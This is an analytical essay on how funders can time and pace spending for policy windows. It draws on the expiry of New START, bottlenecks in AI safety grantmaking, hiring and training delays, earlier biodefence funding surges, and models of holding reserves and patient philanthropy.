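New philanthropic money appeared in April 2025, when the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, announced a consortium of funders that would distribute $10.2 million over two years. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) lists the backers as Carnegie, Longview, PAX sapiens and Founders Pledge. The total comes to $5.1 million a year, almost exactly the gap Toma had forecast. But she had already counted Longview's giving, so the consortium probably closed only part of the gap.

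The consortium announced the results of its first open call on 29 January 2026, a week before New START expired. A researcher who received a grant that week could not have finished a paper before the treaty expired, let alone built a relationship with someone advising the president. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Twelve organizations receive $5.4 million in grants* (2026) reports nearly 500 applications, of which about one in forty succeeded. Many of the rejected projects may have been weak, so the success rate is poor evidence of how much more the field could have spent well.

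The consortium meant its grants to cover both immediate and long-term dangers, and there is no sign that it planned them around the treaty. Carnegie Corporation of New York also describes support for 20 organisations, eight of them chosen through the same call, for work such as training young specialists and simulating ways to calm a nuclear crisis. On the day the treaty expired, Ploughshares, a foundation that funds many arms control groups, published a statement on its grantees' work, *The New START treaty expired* (2026). No funder seems to have announced an emergency fund or reserve for the expiry.

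The Patient Philanthropy Fund, which invests money until a better moment to give it, had helped pay for Toma's 2022 report, which argued that funders should give within the next three years. She called this a "pivotal moment" because MacArthur's departure let new funders reshape a small field cheaply while nuclear dangers were growing, not because of a burst of political attention. Her timing also suited the treaty, since a specialist funded from 2022 would have had more than three years' experience by the time of Putin's offer. One of her main uncertainties was how well existing groups could absorb a large influx of money.

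### Advocates of a larger arsenal prepared for the same date

People who wanted more nuclear weapons also knew when the treaty would expire. In 2023 members of the House Armed Services Committee called Biden's extension of the treaty "naive", and a bipartisan commission on nuclear strategy recommended a broad range of options for expanding the arsenal. In June 2024 Pranay Vaddi, Biden's senior arms control official at the National Security Council, said the country might need to deploy more weapons in the coming years. Biden's strategy that year did not order an increase, which left the decision to his successor.

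The clearest preparation for the expiry was funding to reopen missile launch tubes on US submarines. The Navy had disabled four tubes on each of its ballistic missile submarines to comply with New START. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Congress provided $62 million in July 2025 to reopen them, for work starting after 1 March 2026. Supporters of the measure had therefore secured funding seven months before the treaty expired, for work that could begin less than four weeks after it did. The sum is small for a weapons programme but larger than Toma's estimate of total private giving to nuclear issues in a year.

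On 6 February Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that the United States had weapons in reserve that it could deploy if the president chose. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) predicted that members of Congress and defence contractors would increasingly press Trump to deploy them. In August, new US guidance was set to embrace limited nuclear war, according to *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), also from the Arms Control Association, which opposes the policy.

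Either country could expand its arsenal quickly. The United States could load bombers within days or weeks, but adding 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines would take many months. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that both arsenals could nearly double if each side loaded everything it could, though it considers this highly unlikely.

Supporters of expansion also needed fewer people to agree with them. A president can order more warheads onto missiles without asking another country, whereas a new limit requires Russia's consent and perhaps China's. If the limit is a treaty, two-thirds of the Senate must also approve it. In the Senate elected in November, that would take at least 11 Republicans even if every Democrat voted in favour.

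This imbalance existed when the treaty was new. In 2010 a group of Republican senators led by Jon Kyl demanded a long-term plan and budget for modernising nuclear weapons before they would consider ratifying New START. They used the same policy window as arms control advocates to seek funding that would outlast the treaty. The Obama administration sent revised spending plans, and the Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, though Kyl still voted against it.

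### Did attention make the work more valuable?

The expiry of New START drew attention from the press, the public and Congress. In the week ending 6 February, more than 130 news outlets cited the Arms Control Association's staff. The association's *The Growing Push to Halt and Reverse the New Nuclear Arms Race* (2026) reports that sixteen organisations ran a joint appeal that produced over 70,000 letters to Congress from about 16,000 people. Two Senate committees had held hearings on the subject by the time the treaty ended, and Democrats in both houses introduced resolutions urging Trump to negotiate. In a 2026 poll, 91 per cent of registered voters wanted a deal with Russia to keep or lower the limits. The question did not mention what the United States might have to give up for such a deal, so the figure shows little about how hard voters would push for one.

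Most of this probably raised the issue's visibility but did little to help replace the treaty. Congress cannot open negotiations with Moscow, and the letters asked representatives only to support such negotiations publicly. Only two presidents and a handful of envoys could have kept the limits. In Kingdon's terms, the problem was on the agenda and the proposals were ready, but the political conditions for adopting them never arose. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, had already proposed an informal agreement between Trump and Putin to keep the caps while their governments worked on a longer deal. The envoys in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed much the same thing, but this is weak evidence of Quincy's influence because Putin had publicly made a similar offer the previous September.

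The reports from Abu Dhabi allow a more hopeful reading. If the two sides were close to a six-month understanding, an adviser whom one of the American envoys trusted could have achieved more that week than the rest of the field achieved all winter. A funder would have had to support the right person for years beforehand, probably without knowing who the envoys would be, because starting in January would have been too late.

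Money may have been more useful for preventing a build-up, because Congress decides what to pay for. For example, the Federation of American Scientists expects "significant internal opposition" to reopening the submarine tubes, and the Democrats who take control of both houses in January 2027 can question the spending or refuse to approve more. Advocates have established ways to influence these decisions through hearings, committee staff and the annual defence bill. The expiry probably did raise the value of arms control work here, since there was little reason to fight over the tubes while the treaty kept them closed.

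The field was poorly equipped to contest weapons budgets. MacArthur's evaluation found that it was strong on publications but had not engaged the public in building political power. In 2022 Toma knew of only two groups focused on nuclear weapons that combined lobbying with political donations: Ploughshares and Council for a Livable World. Lockheed Martin alone spent $12.8 million on lobbying in 2020, more than a quarter of Toma's estimate for all nuclear philanthropy, though it lobbied on every kind of defence business. A funder who wanted to contest weapons budgets after the expiry would have found few organisations able to take the money.

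### Experts for a later negotiation

A better reason to fund the field is that governments may one day negotiate again and will then need people who know how to limit and count nuclear weapons. New START took nearly a year to negotiate, even with inspection rules from the 1991 treaty to build on. Any successor would have to deal with problems New START avoided, such as Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. It might also have to work without inspectors. Under a proposal co-written by an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, countries would agree to monitor each other's missiles and bombers with satellites and other remote sensors. Officials cannot work out such a scheme in the few weeks after a successful summit.

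The Shenzhen statement shows what such people might be asked to do first. *From declaration to feasibility*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations, suggests starting with an agreement between the United States, Russia and China to give notice of missile launches, since Russia already has such agreements with the other two. China could also set up a round-the-clock centre to exchange warnings, like those in Washington and Moscow. On 11 September 2001, the American centre reassured the Kremlin that US forces were not preparing to act against Russia. A more ambitious step would be a voluntary cap of 700 deployed missiles and bombers for each country, which was the New START limit. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks China is unlikely to exceed that number even if it loads all its launchers, so Beijing would give up little by accepting.

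Keeping specialists is cheap compared with most things a funder might save for. The Arms Control Association's entire 2021 budget came to about $140,000 per full-time employee. At that rate, 20 specialists would cost less than $3 million a year. They would also be useful if an accident or a nuclear test, rather than a summit, forced governments to talk.

This argument depends on a negotiation that may never come. The United States and Russia have agreed to no new limits since 2010, and talks between Washington and Beijing in November 2023 stopped after one meeting. A funder could therefore pay for experts for another 15 years and never learn whether they were any good. It can reduce that risk by checking whether officials consult the people it supports, hire them or use their work when no negotiation is under way. The argument also justifies funding only a limited number of specialists, because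 three governments that are barely talking can use only so much advice. It does not justify saving a large sum to spend in the week the next treaty expires.

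## Why can a field not turn new money into policy work at once?

The Carnegie consortium's nuclear grants came too late to affect the expiry of New START. Before new money can influence policy, a funder has to find and assess a project, and the grantee has to hire people. The recruits then have to be trained by experienced staff and earn enough trust from officials for their advice to be taken. Each step can take months. Extra money greatly shortens some of these delays but hardly affects others.

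### Finding and assessing a grant

The best figures on the first delay come from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Its technical AI safety team made $40 million of grants in 2024 and expected to make over $140 million in 2025, according to *three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025). The team roughly tripled its staff over the same year and judged that the impact of each dollar stayed about the same. If so, it had been missing good grants in 2024 because it had too few people to find them.

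That judgement is the team's own, and Mendel published it in a post meant to recruit more grantmakers. Research often takes years to show results, so nobody could have measured the impact of most of the 2025 grants by the end of that year. The figures also concern technical research, not advocacy. A research group can spend part of a large grant on computing power within weeks, but a policy group can buy little besides advertising that quickly.

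Grantmakers help start and expand projects as well as sorting applications. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) draws on two and a half years in Coefficient Giving's AI policy team to describe writing plans for organisations that do not exist yet and then looking for people to found them. Mendel gives an example from research, where someone asked him for $10,000 of computing power and their conversations led to a $1 million grant for a much bigger project. How much money a field can use therefore depends partly on how many grantmakers are looking for ways to use it.

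Hazell also made the often-repeated estimate that only the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide assess and recommend AI safety grants. He says that he has low confidence in this figure, that it took him 20 minutes to produce, and that a wider definition would give 70 to 90. He expected this group to direct more than $1 billion in 2026, or at least $17 million to $33 million each. At Coefficient Giving, he regularly saw promising proposals wait too long or get rejected because nobody had time to study them. The foundation paused its open call for AI governance proposals partly to give staff more time to create projects.

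Muehlhauser (2026), a managing director at Coefficient Giving, writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that when the foundation hires one fewer grantmaker, the millions that person would have granted usually sit in an account for another year. Some readers were not convinced. One sometimes assesses grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires temporary staff to investigate for a month or two and then give away millions. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked why Coefficient Giving had not already funded them. Muehlhauser replied that some groups want other donors, some would use the money well but not well enough to meet the foundation's standard, and some are waiting for staff to look at them again.

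So the shortage of grantmakers depends partly on how thorough a funder wants to be. Less scrutiny would get money out faster but lead to more bad grants. That may be reasonable when a policy window could close within months. It is harder to justify for lobbying, where a clumsy group can annoy officials whom other groups also need to work with.

Funders can cut this delay a lot. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an AI safety institute 12 days after its first conversation with him. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for proposals about countries other than the United States and China, promises a decision within eight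 weeks.

Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people have grown accordingly, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. These figures are higher than Mendel's because they cover more kinds of work. Its biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. The foundation still says a lack of staff time is the main thing holding it back.

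Even after a funder commits money, the grantee needs time to turn it into work, so a faster decision may only shift some of the wait to the grantee. Coefficient Giving's $68 million grant to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, covers three years. Tsimerman got his decision in 12 days, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, his institute hopes to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and to have 30 to 100 by September 2027.

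### Hiring

Hiring in Washington can take months after the money arrives. Balsa Research is a small group that wants to reform the Jones Act, which restricts shipping between US ports to American vessels. *Giving Tuesday* (Zvi, 2026) reproduces a fundraising letter in which Balsa says that in late 2025 it received enough money to expand. Its first full-time analyst in Washington started about six months later, in May 2026.

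A policy window opened in between, in March 2026, when the US government broadly waived the Jones Act for petroleum products after war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. The waiver was due to expire in February 2027. If Balsa had received its money only when the waiver began, and had hired at the same pace, the analyst would have started around September, when more than half the window had passed. But by the time the waiver began, Balsa had already studied all 93 ships that qualify under the act, and it finished a follow-up study in September.

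Balsa asked donors for $650,000, which it said would let it grow about as fast as was realistic over the next 12 months. Charities have an incentive to give donors a high figure, so this is fairly good evidence of a limit on how much money a group of its size can use to grow in a year.

Higher salaries can help groups hire faster, and Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to offer them. But the field gains very little when one policy group hires an analyst from another. To add a full person, it has to recruit from outside, for example from a law firm, a technology company or a university. Mendel says he was the only candidate still under consideration when he got his offer, and that most people with the right knowledge were settled in other jobs.

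The law also imposes a delay that money cannot shorten. Senior Senate aides may not lobby the Senate for a year after they leave. A group that hires one in the first month of a policy window can use her advice at once, but the window may close before she can lobby her former colleagues.

### Penrose's limit on growth

In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), the economist Edith Penrose argued that a firm's managers limit how fast it can grow, even if nothing limits how large it can eventually become. New managers are useful only once they know the firm and its people, which they learn by working with the existing managers. Those managers have limited time to plan an expansion and bring people in. Once the recruits have settled, they can help train the next group. A firm that hires faster than this process allows becomes less efficient.

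Suppose a think tank has four senior analysts and hires eight juniors during a policy window. In the first months, each junior takes up a quarter of a senior analyst's time and does a fifth as much useful work as a senior. The seniors have half their time left for their own work, which equals two full-time analysts, and the juniors add the equivalent of 1.6. The think tank's total output therefore falls from the equivalent of four senior analysts to 3.6. Later, when each junior needs only a tenth of a senior's time and does half as much work as a senior, output rises to 7.2. If the window has closed by then, hiring the juniors has reduced what the think tank achieved while it was open.

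If the think tank had hired 16 juniors, training them would have taken all the seniors' time. The number of experienced people therefore limits growth over several years. If each can train two recruits at once, and a recruit needs 18 months before she can train others, a group can at most triple its experienced staff every 18 months. A group with four experienced people would need at least three years to reach 36, whatever its budget.

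Muehlhauser describes much the same limit. He says several people Coefficient Giving hired during or straight after university moved a lot of money within their first 18 months, but that the organisation can take on only so many of them before it needs more experienced managers. In the same discussion, Hazell agrees that senior people are in shorter supply. Mendel's team tripled, but it is a weak counterexample because it still had only three grant investigators at the end of 2025, and adding a couple of people to a tiny team is much easier than expanding an organisation from 50 people to 150.

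A group with money can partly overcome the limit by hiring a manager who has already run a policy team. She still has to learn how her new colleagues work, but she can be useful within weeks. But if her old team was in the same field, that team has lost a manager.

### Officials' trust

A trained analyst with a good proposal still needs someone in government to read it. In *The Flood*, an essay on the political donations he expected from employees of AI companies, Leicht claims that only a few Washington groups can use such money, namely those with established advocacy organisations, reputable political action committees and people working in Congress. He says people in Washington distrust newcomers who spend freely without a record. He thinks a group needs time there, senior staff whom politicians already respect, and messages it has tested and polled. Money pays for the polling and may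 attract the senior staff, but a new group still needs time to build a record.

Leicht doesn't count these groups, and he admits some bias. He liked the draft bill by Obernolte and Trahan, which several safety groups rejected, and he wants donors to fund organisations with other strategies. His complaint is therefore partly about what the existing groups believe rather than how much money they can handle. Still, his claim fits what happened after 2023, and it is the closest thing to evidence on how much new money advocacy groups can absorb.

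He also expects extra money to achieve less because opponents respond to it. Once a group has persuaded some politicians and helped them stick to a position, more spending mostly goes into contested elections. There, a visible donor attracts opposing donors, who can do damage with much less money. If he is right, better hiring alone would not prevent the returns on political spending from falling.

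Elections are one of the few uses of money with a short delay, because a committee can spend millions on television advertising with few staff. In the midterm campaign, political action committees favouring AI safety had become a major source of funding by October, while their main rival had reported no new donations in the latest quarter (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Chen (2026) notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic has gone public, which lets its employees turn shares into donations. How much money the slower kinds of work can absorb will therefore matter more.

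A group can also lose trust it has earned. An article in HSToday, a homeland security news site, describes how presidents have repeatedly abolished and restored the senior White House posts for biodefence. The Obama administration removed one after the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, appointed a temporary coordinator when Ebola arrived in 2014, and later created a new directorate. The Trump administration closed that directorate, and the Biden administration restored it in 2021. After each change, outside experts who had spent years getting to know an official may have had to start again with somebody else.

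### Two earlier surges of money

Congress has twice increased a field's funding quickly enough to show what happens to the field. Between 1998 and 2003 it doubled the yearly budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, from about $13.6 billion to about $27 billion, which is growth of 15 per cent a year.

The agency had little trouble spending the money, because it already had a system for reviewing applications and had been turning down good proposals from thousands of trained scientists. The trouble came when the growth stopped. Universities had built laboratories and hired young researchers, who now needed grants of their own. Applications kept rising after 2003 while the budget failed to keep up with inflation, and the success rate fell from about three in ten to about one in five by 2006. Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen's *What If Congress Doubled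 R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009) argues that such a sudden rise and halt in funding is harmful, particularly to people early in their careers.

The same growth would probably be harder to manage in a policy field, because it has fewer trained people waiting for money. If a foundation pays for 100 new analysts during a window and stops funding them when attention fades, the field will likewise have more people competing for less money. Some of the best analysts may leave, including those who would have trained the next group.

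Biodefence grew much faster after the anthrax letters of 2001. The federal government spent well under $1 billion on civilian biodefence in that fiscal year and about $4 billion in the next. In 2004 Congress passed the Project BioShield Act, which set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and drugs against biological weapons.

Companies could not always make what the government now had money to buy. In November 2004 the government signed its first large BioShield contract, worth $877.5 million, for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. The guaranteed money had attracted VaxGen, a small company that had never brought a vaccine to market. VaxGen had problems with the vaccine's stability and missed a deadline for starting a clinical trial, and the government cancelled the contract in December 2006.

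Haste had a different effect on BioWatch, the network of detectors that the government set up in American cities in 2003. According to HSToday, officials used the technology then available and planned to replace it as better equipment appeared. They were still using it 18 years later, and it performed poorly. By contrast, Congress took until 2006 to create the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which develops medical countermeasures and helped greatly with COVID-19. BioWatch shows that a stopgap can stay in use long after there has been time to improve it, though two programmes are too few to establish that slower work lasts better.

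The money also meant that more people worked with dangerous pathogens. HSToday lists several later accidents. In 2014 safety failures at the CDC may have exposed 75 staff to anthrax, and an army site in Utah sent out poorly inactivated anthrax samples between 2005 and 2015. Laboratories had accidents before 2001 too, so the surge in funding may not have caused these. But it created more work that could go wrong, and governments had to expand training and laboratory supervision just as fast to keep the risk from rising. The nearest equivalent in advocacy is an inexperienced lobbyist giving a legislator a wrong figure in a hearing.

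### What a delay costs during a window

Suppose policy windows last *D* months on average, and new money takes *L* months to become useful work. If an open window is equally likely to close in any month, however long it has already been open, then window lengths follow an exponential distribution, and the chance that the window is still open when the work is ready is e^(−*L*/*D*).

| Delay before money becomes useful work | Windows average 6 months | Windows average 12 months | Windows average 24 months |
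|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 61% | 78% | 88% |
| 9 months | 22% | 47% | 69% |
| 18 months | 5% | 22% | 47% |

If windows last 12 months on average, a group that needs nine months to get ready has slightly less than an even chance of being in time, and even then it may have little time left. Counting late arrivals as zero, the group gets an average of *D*e^(−*L*/*D*) useful months, where *D* is the average window length and *L* is the delay. That is 9.3 months for a three-month delay, 5.7 for nine months and 2.7 for 18 months.

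Suppose a new group needs 18 months to get ready: two for the grant decision, six for hiring, six for training and four for getting to know officials. If the funder decides in 12 days instead of two months, the chance of being ready in time rises only from 22 to about 25 per cent. Under the formula, each month saved raises the chance by about 9 per cent of its previous value, whichever step the month comes from. A funder should therefore save the months that cost least to save. Faster decisions usually cost little, but they can save only a limited amount of time, and most of the remaining delay comes from finding and preparing people.

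The formula fits scheduled windows badly. Everyone knew when New START would expire, so a grant was either early enough or too late. The formula may also be wrong for some unscheduled windows. If every window lasted exactly 12 months, a nine-month delay would always leave three months for useful work and an 18-month delay would leave none. Real windows probably fall between the formula and this fixed-length case, because they become more likely to close as attention fades.

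Missing one window doesn't waste all the money, because a group that starts too late, like the AI policy groups founded in 2023, can prepare for the next one. The formula measures only the chance of helping in the current window, so it applies best to money meant to influence a particular bill.

### How a window changes the delay

A window also changes *L* itself by shortening the last step, because officials who once ignored advocates become willing to meet them. Zvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, quotes an interview with Nate Soares, whose research institute has long warned about advanced AI. Soares used to fight for lawmakers' attention. After the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic researcher's public resignation, he had a meeting in Washington with one representative, and about six members of Congress came through the room asking questions. But Soares was already well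 known for his views, and an analyst at a group that opened the previous month would probably not have attracted as much interest.

People who would not normally consider policy work also start to apply. This makes junior posts easier to fill but gives grantmakers more to read. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from a charity whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, says that a single call for proposals can bring in 500 projects. At two hours each, one person would need about six months to read them. Slow decisions can also lose good candidates. The guide describes two researchers whom Coefficient Giving funded as they were leaving a large AI company to start an organisation. Both had other offers, and one of the funder's grantmakers thinks a slower decision would probably have lost them.

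Competition for experienced people gets worse at the same time, because companies want to influence the same laws. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from a group that investigates government misconduct, reports that lobbying spending jumped in the third quarter of 2026, as the industry faced criticism from both parties. The total does not show whom the companies hired, but people who know the relevant committees would be an obvious choice, and a non-profit can rarely match a large company's pay. Advocacy groups with new grants may also compete with each other to hire the same former aide.

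These effects help some organisations and hurt others. Suppose windows last 12 months on average, and a new group would need nine months to get ready in an ordinary year. Eager officials might save it one month, but competition for staff adds three, so its delay grows to 11 months and its chance of being ready in time falls from 47 to 40 per cent. An established group with trained staff does not need to hire, so if officials' interest cuts its delay from three months to two, its chance rises from 78 to 85 per cent. Once those staff are fully occupied, the established group loses this advantage, because it also has to find and train people in the middle of the window, when hiring is most expensive.

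## How much money should be held back for future windows?

Slow hiring and training reduce the value of saved money as well as new money. Whether to save for a policy window therefore depends on how long hiring and training take, how often windows open, and how likely the money is to still be useful when one opens.

### When is a saved dollar worth more?

Suppose a funder can spend a dollar on ordinary work today, which achieves one unit of value, or hold it until the next window. Windows open at random, at an average rate of *p* a year. The reserve may also become useless, at rate *d* a year, because a catastrophe could happen first, the funder could lose its sense of purpose, or AI could change society so much that charitable money no longer matters. While it is held, the reserve grows at rate *g* a year. If the work is ready in time, which has probability *a*, a dollar spent on it during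 a window achieves *m* times as much as a dollar spent on ordinary work.

After *t* years the dollar has grown to e^(*gt*), and the chance that it is still useful is e^(−*dt*). The first window opens around that moment with probability density *p*e^(−*pt*). Multiplying these three terms and adding up over every possible *t* gives *p*/(*p* + *d* − *g*), as long as *p* + *d* is greater than *g*. This is the average sum the funder will have when the window opens, counting a useless reserve as zero. Holding the dollar therefore beats spending it if

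*m* · *a* · *p*/(*p* + *d* − *g*) > 1

This illustration assumes a window every five years on average (*p* = 0.2), a 10 per cent yearly risk (*d* = 0.1) and 5 per cent growth (*g* = 0.05). It also assumes that a dollar spent in a window is worth three ordinary ones (*m* = 3), which is the weakest input because nobody seems to have measured it. If windows last 12 months on average, the delay formula gives an *a* of 0.472 for work that takes nine months to prepare and 0.223 for work that takes 18.

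| Example | Value of holding $1 | Value of *m* needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Three months to get ready | 1.87 | 1.6 |
| Nine months | 1.13 | 2.6 |
| 18 months | 0.54 | 5.6 |
| Nine months, with *d* raised to 0.3 | 0.63 | 4.8 |

The funder should hold the dollar, by a narrow margin, if the delay is nine months, but spend it if the delay is 18 months. A saved dollar is worth more than three times as much to a group that can act within three months as to one that needs 18, so saving makes most sense for a field that already has trained people.

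Raising *d* from 0.1 to 0.3 also reverses the decision, because the chance that the reserve becomes useless within five years rises from 39 to 78 per cent. If windows open once a decade, the value in the nine-month example falls from 1.13 to 0.94. That frequency may fit pandemics better than AI, where attention returned in less than three years.

By this calculation, holding money looks much better for a scheduled window. If the date is five years away, a held dollar keeps about 78 cents of its value, and groups can hire beforehand, so *a* is close to 1. With *m* at 3, holding the dollar is worth 2.3. But *m* can be low even when everyone knows the date, as the expiry of New START suggests.

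The formula also undervalues ordinary spending, because it counts only what a dollar achieves today. Some of that dollar trains an analyst who will still be there when the window opens. If her training adds 0.4 units of value then, spending the dollar is worth 1.4 units, which is more than holding it is worth in the nine-month example.

### Why the answer is a share

Taken literally, the formula would have the funder hold all its money or none of it, because it gives every dollar the same value. In practice, returns diminish. As a funder moves money out of ordinary work, it has to give up increasingly good projects, while each addition to the reserve pays for something less useful than the last. It should stop when the next dollar would do as much good in ordinary work as in the reserve.

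Suppose that value grows with the square root of spending, so four times the money achieves twice as much. Ignore investment growth for the moment. A funder that holds a share *h* of its budget and spends the rest can expect a total value proportional to

√(1 − *h*) + *k*√*h*, where *k* = *m* · *a* · *p*/(*p* + *d*)

This is highest when √*h* = *k*√(1 − *h*), which gives *h* = *k*²/(1 + *k*²). If returns are logarithmic instead, the same reasoning gives *h* = *k*/(1 + *k*).

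| Example | Share to hold, square-root returns | Share to hold, logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| Three months to get ready | 71% | 61% |
| Nine months | 47% | 49% |
| 18 months | 17% | 31% |
| Nine months, with *d* raised to 0.3 | 24% | 36% |

The funder should hold some money back even with an 18-month delay, when a typical dollar is better spent now. The first million dollars available in a window would pay for the most urgent work, while the last million of ordinary spending pays for the least urgent. With $10 million, a nine-month delay and returns that grow with the square root of spending, a funder should hold about $4.7 million. It can then expect about 38 per cent more value than from spending everything at once.

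That gain depends heavily on the assumed curve. Both curves make the first dollar spent on any activity extremely valuable, so under either one it is always best to split the money. Real organisations have fixed costs, and the only group that could have used the reserve may close if its quiet-year budget falls too low. Investment growth matters much less over these periods. Growth of 5 per cent a year raises the square-root shares in the last three examples by two to four percentage points and does not change the logarithmic shares.

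For a large funder, this share may also exceed what the field could use during a window. The funder should then hold back only as much as the field could use.

### Trammell's case for waiting longer

If a dollar spent in a window achieves no more than an ordinary one, and the money can always be used in time, *m* and *a* are both 1. Holding money is then better only if its growth rate, *g*, is greater than the risk of losing its use, *d*. The economist Philip Trammell thinks this is often true for patient donors, who care as much about good done in a hundred years as about the same good done today.

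Phil Trammell argued for patient philanthropy in an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’…* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020). The US stock market has returned over 7 per cent a year for a century, and money growing at that rate doubles roughly every decade and multiplies about a thousandfold in a hundred years. Later donors will also know more. A donor two centuries ago could not have paid for bed nets against malaria, because nobody understood how the disease spread. It would also be a coincidence if the present were the moment when money could do the most good.

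Trammell uses land to show how cheaply a patient person can buy influence over the future. A hundred-year lease costs about 90 per cent of the price of buying the land outright, so someone who buys the land and sells the lease pays about 10 per cent of the price for control of the land once the lease ends.

The case for holding money back is stronger when other donors are less patient. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2024) models two funders who support the same cause but differ in patience. In the simplest version, the impatient funder pays for everything early on and the patient one spends nothing until later, because any early spending would go to work that the other would have funded anyway. The impatient funder gains from moving first, because it can spend even faster knowing that the patient one will pay later. *Discounting for patient philanthropists*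 (Trammell 2020) concludes that, under standard assumptions, patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances.

The 2024 paper also gives a benchmark for a funder spending alone. With logarithmic returns, the best plan is to spend a constant share of the remaining money each year, equal to the rate at which the funder discounts the future. A steady risk of the money becoming useless raises that rate, just as impatience does. So a funder with *d* at 0.1 and no other reason to hurry would spend 10 per cent a year, and one with *d* at 0.3 would spend 30 per cent, whatever the interest rate.

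The common objections to patient philanthropy are that, during a long wait, war or financial collapse might destroy a foundation, its trustees might abandon its aims, or the world might become so rich that the foundation's gifts achieve little. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (Bouchard, 2025) estimates the effect of growing wealth. If $10 billion were spent now on GiveWell's recommended charities, it would save at least 1.8 million lives. The same amount invested at 7 per cent for a century would grow to $8.68 trillion. But if poor countries had by then become as rich as the United States is today, saving a life might cost $7.5 million, and the $8.68 trillion would save about 1.16 million lives.

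Trammell replied in the comments that his argument did not depend on waiting a century and allowed for a substantial yearly risk of losing the money. It requires only that some later time is probably better for spending than now, and it applies until patient donors control a large share of the funding. But for catastrophic risks the period before a disaster matters most, and money left over afterwards may be worthless, which makes *d* high. Compound growth is also a weak reason to wait the few years between policy windows. At 5 per cent a year, money grows by only 28 per cent in five years, so the case for a reserve has to rely on *m*.

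Bouchard also objects to saving for emergencies, arguing that donors can keep the money themselves and active foundations can redirect their budgets. This is a fair objection to setting up a special institution, but a reserve is still needed because a foundation can redirect only money it has not already promised, and grants often run for two or three years.

COVID-19 shows how demanding Trammell's standard is for a good time to spend. According to Wiblin and colleagues, he thought it unlikely that patient donors should spend more in response to the pandemic, since most of the damage would come within a few years, and governments and less patient donors were willing to pay. He was right about the emergency, but Congress refused most of the money for preventing the next pandemic. A patient donor might have found an unmet need there in early 2021, when Congress was still spending freely but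 few advocates were available to ask it for a prevention fund.

### A model of spending on AI safety

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) try to calculate how fast funders should spend before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They assume a single funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder can spend money on research, spend it on influence or invest it. Research covers technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI systems. Influence is how much control the funder has over how others develop AGI, whether through personal connections or by getting laws passed.

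Research and influence are both stocks that the funder builds up over time and that lose value if neglected. Research loses about 3 per cent of its value a year. Influence halves in less than three years, because officials and companies change. Influence also gets more expensive as others compete for it. By the model's estimate, a dollar spent on influence bought 60 per cent as much in 2022 as in 2015, and would eventually buy only 2 per cent as much.

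Returns diminish steeply. Yearly additions to research rise with spending to the power 0.3, so doubling spending increases them by 23 per cent. For influence the power is 0.2, and the increase is 15 per cent. The stocks of research and influence combine into a measure of preparedness, and the chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve as preparedness rises. Progress changes the odds slowly at first and then quickly, until extra work adds little. The funder aims to maximise the chance of success, averaged over all the years in which AGI might arrive.

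The best average share of capital to spend from 2022 to 2030 depends on how soon AGI is likely to arrive and how hard it is to make safe.

| Even chance of AGI by | Safety easy | Safety medium | Safety hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | About 25% a year | About 30% | About 35% |
| 2040 | About 18% | About 12% | About 8% |
| 2050 | About 15% | About 10% | About 5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3 per cent of their AI risk money a year. Open Philanthropy, for instance, had spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021, and they assumed that it had earmarked at least a sixth of its $17.8 billion for the subject. The harm from spending too slowly depended on when AGI was likely to arrive and how hard safety was. Compared with spending a steady 4 per cent a year, the best schedule did 39 per cent better if AGI was likely by 2030 and safety was of medium difficulty, but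 less than 2 per cent better if AGI was likely by 2050 and safety was so hard that the problem was nearly hopeless.

The bottom-right and top-right cells of the table differ because a funder facing a hard problem has time to save enough to reach the steep part of the S-curve if the date is distant, but not if it is near. The same reasoning applies to policy work.

The inputs are guesses by Cook, who writes that he thought about each for "at least five minutes", sometimes no longer. Users can set around 40 of them. The assumed starting capital of $4 billion soon proved badly wrong. It drew on an estimate of all the money in the effective altruism movement, which encourages people to give where they can do the most good. More than half of that estimate was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, which disappeared within weeks of publication.

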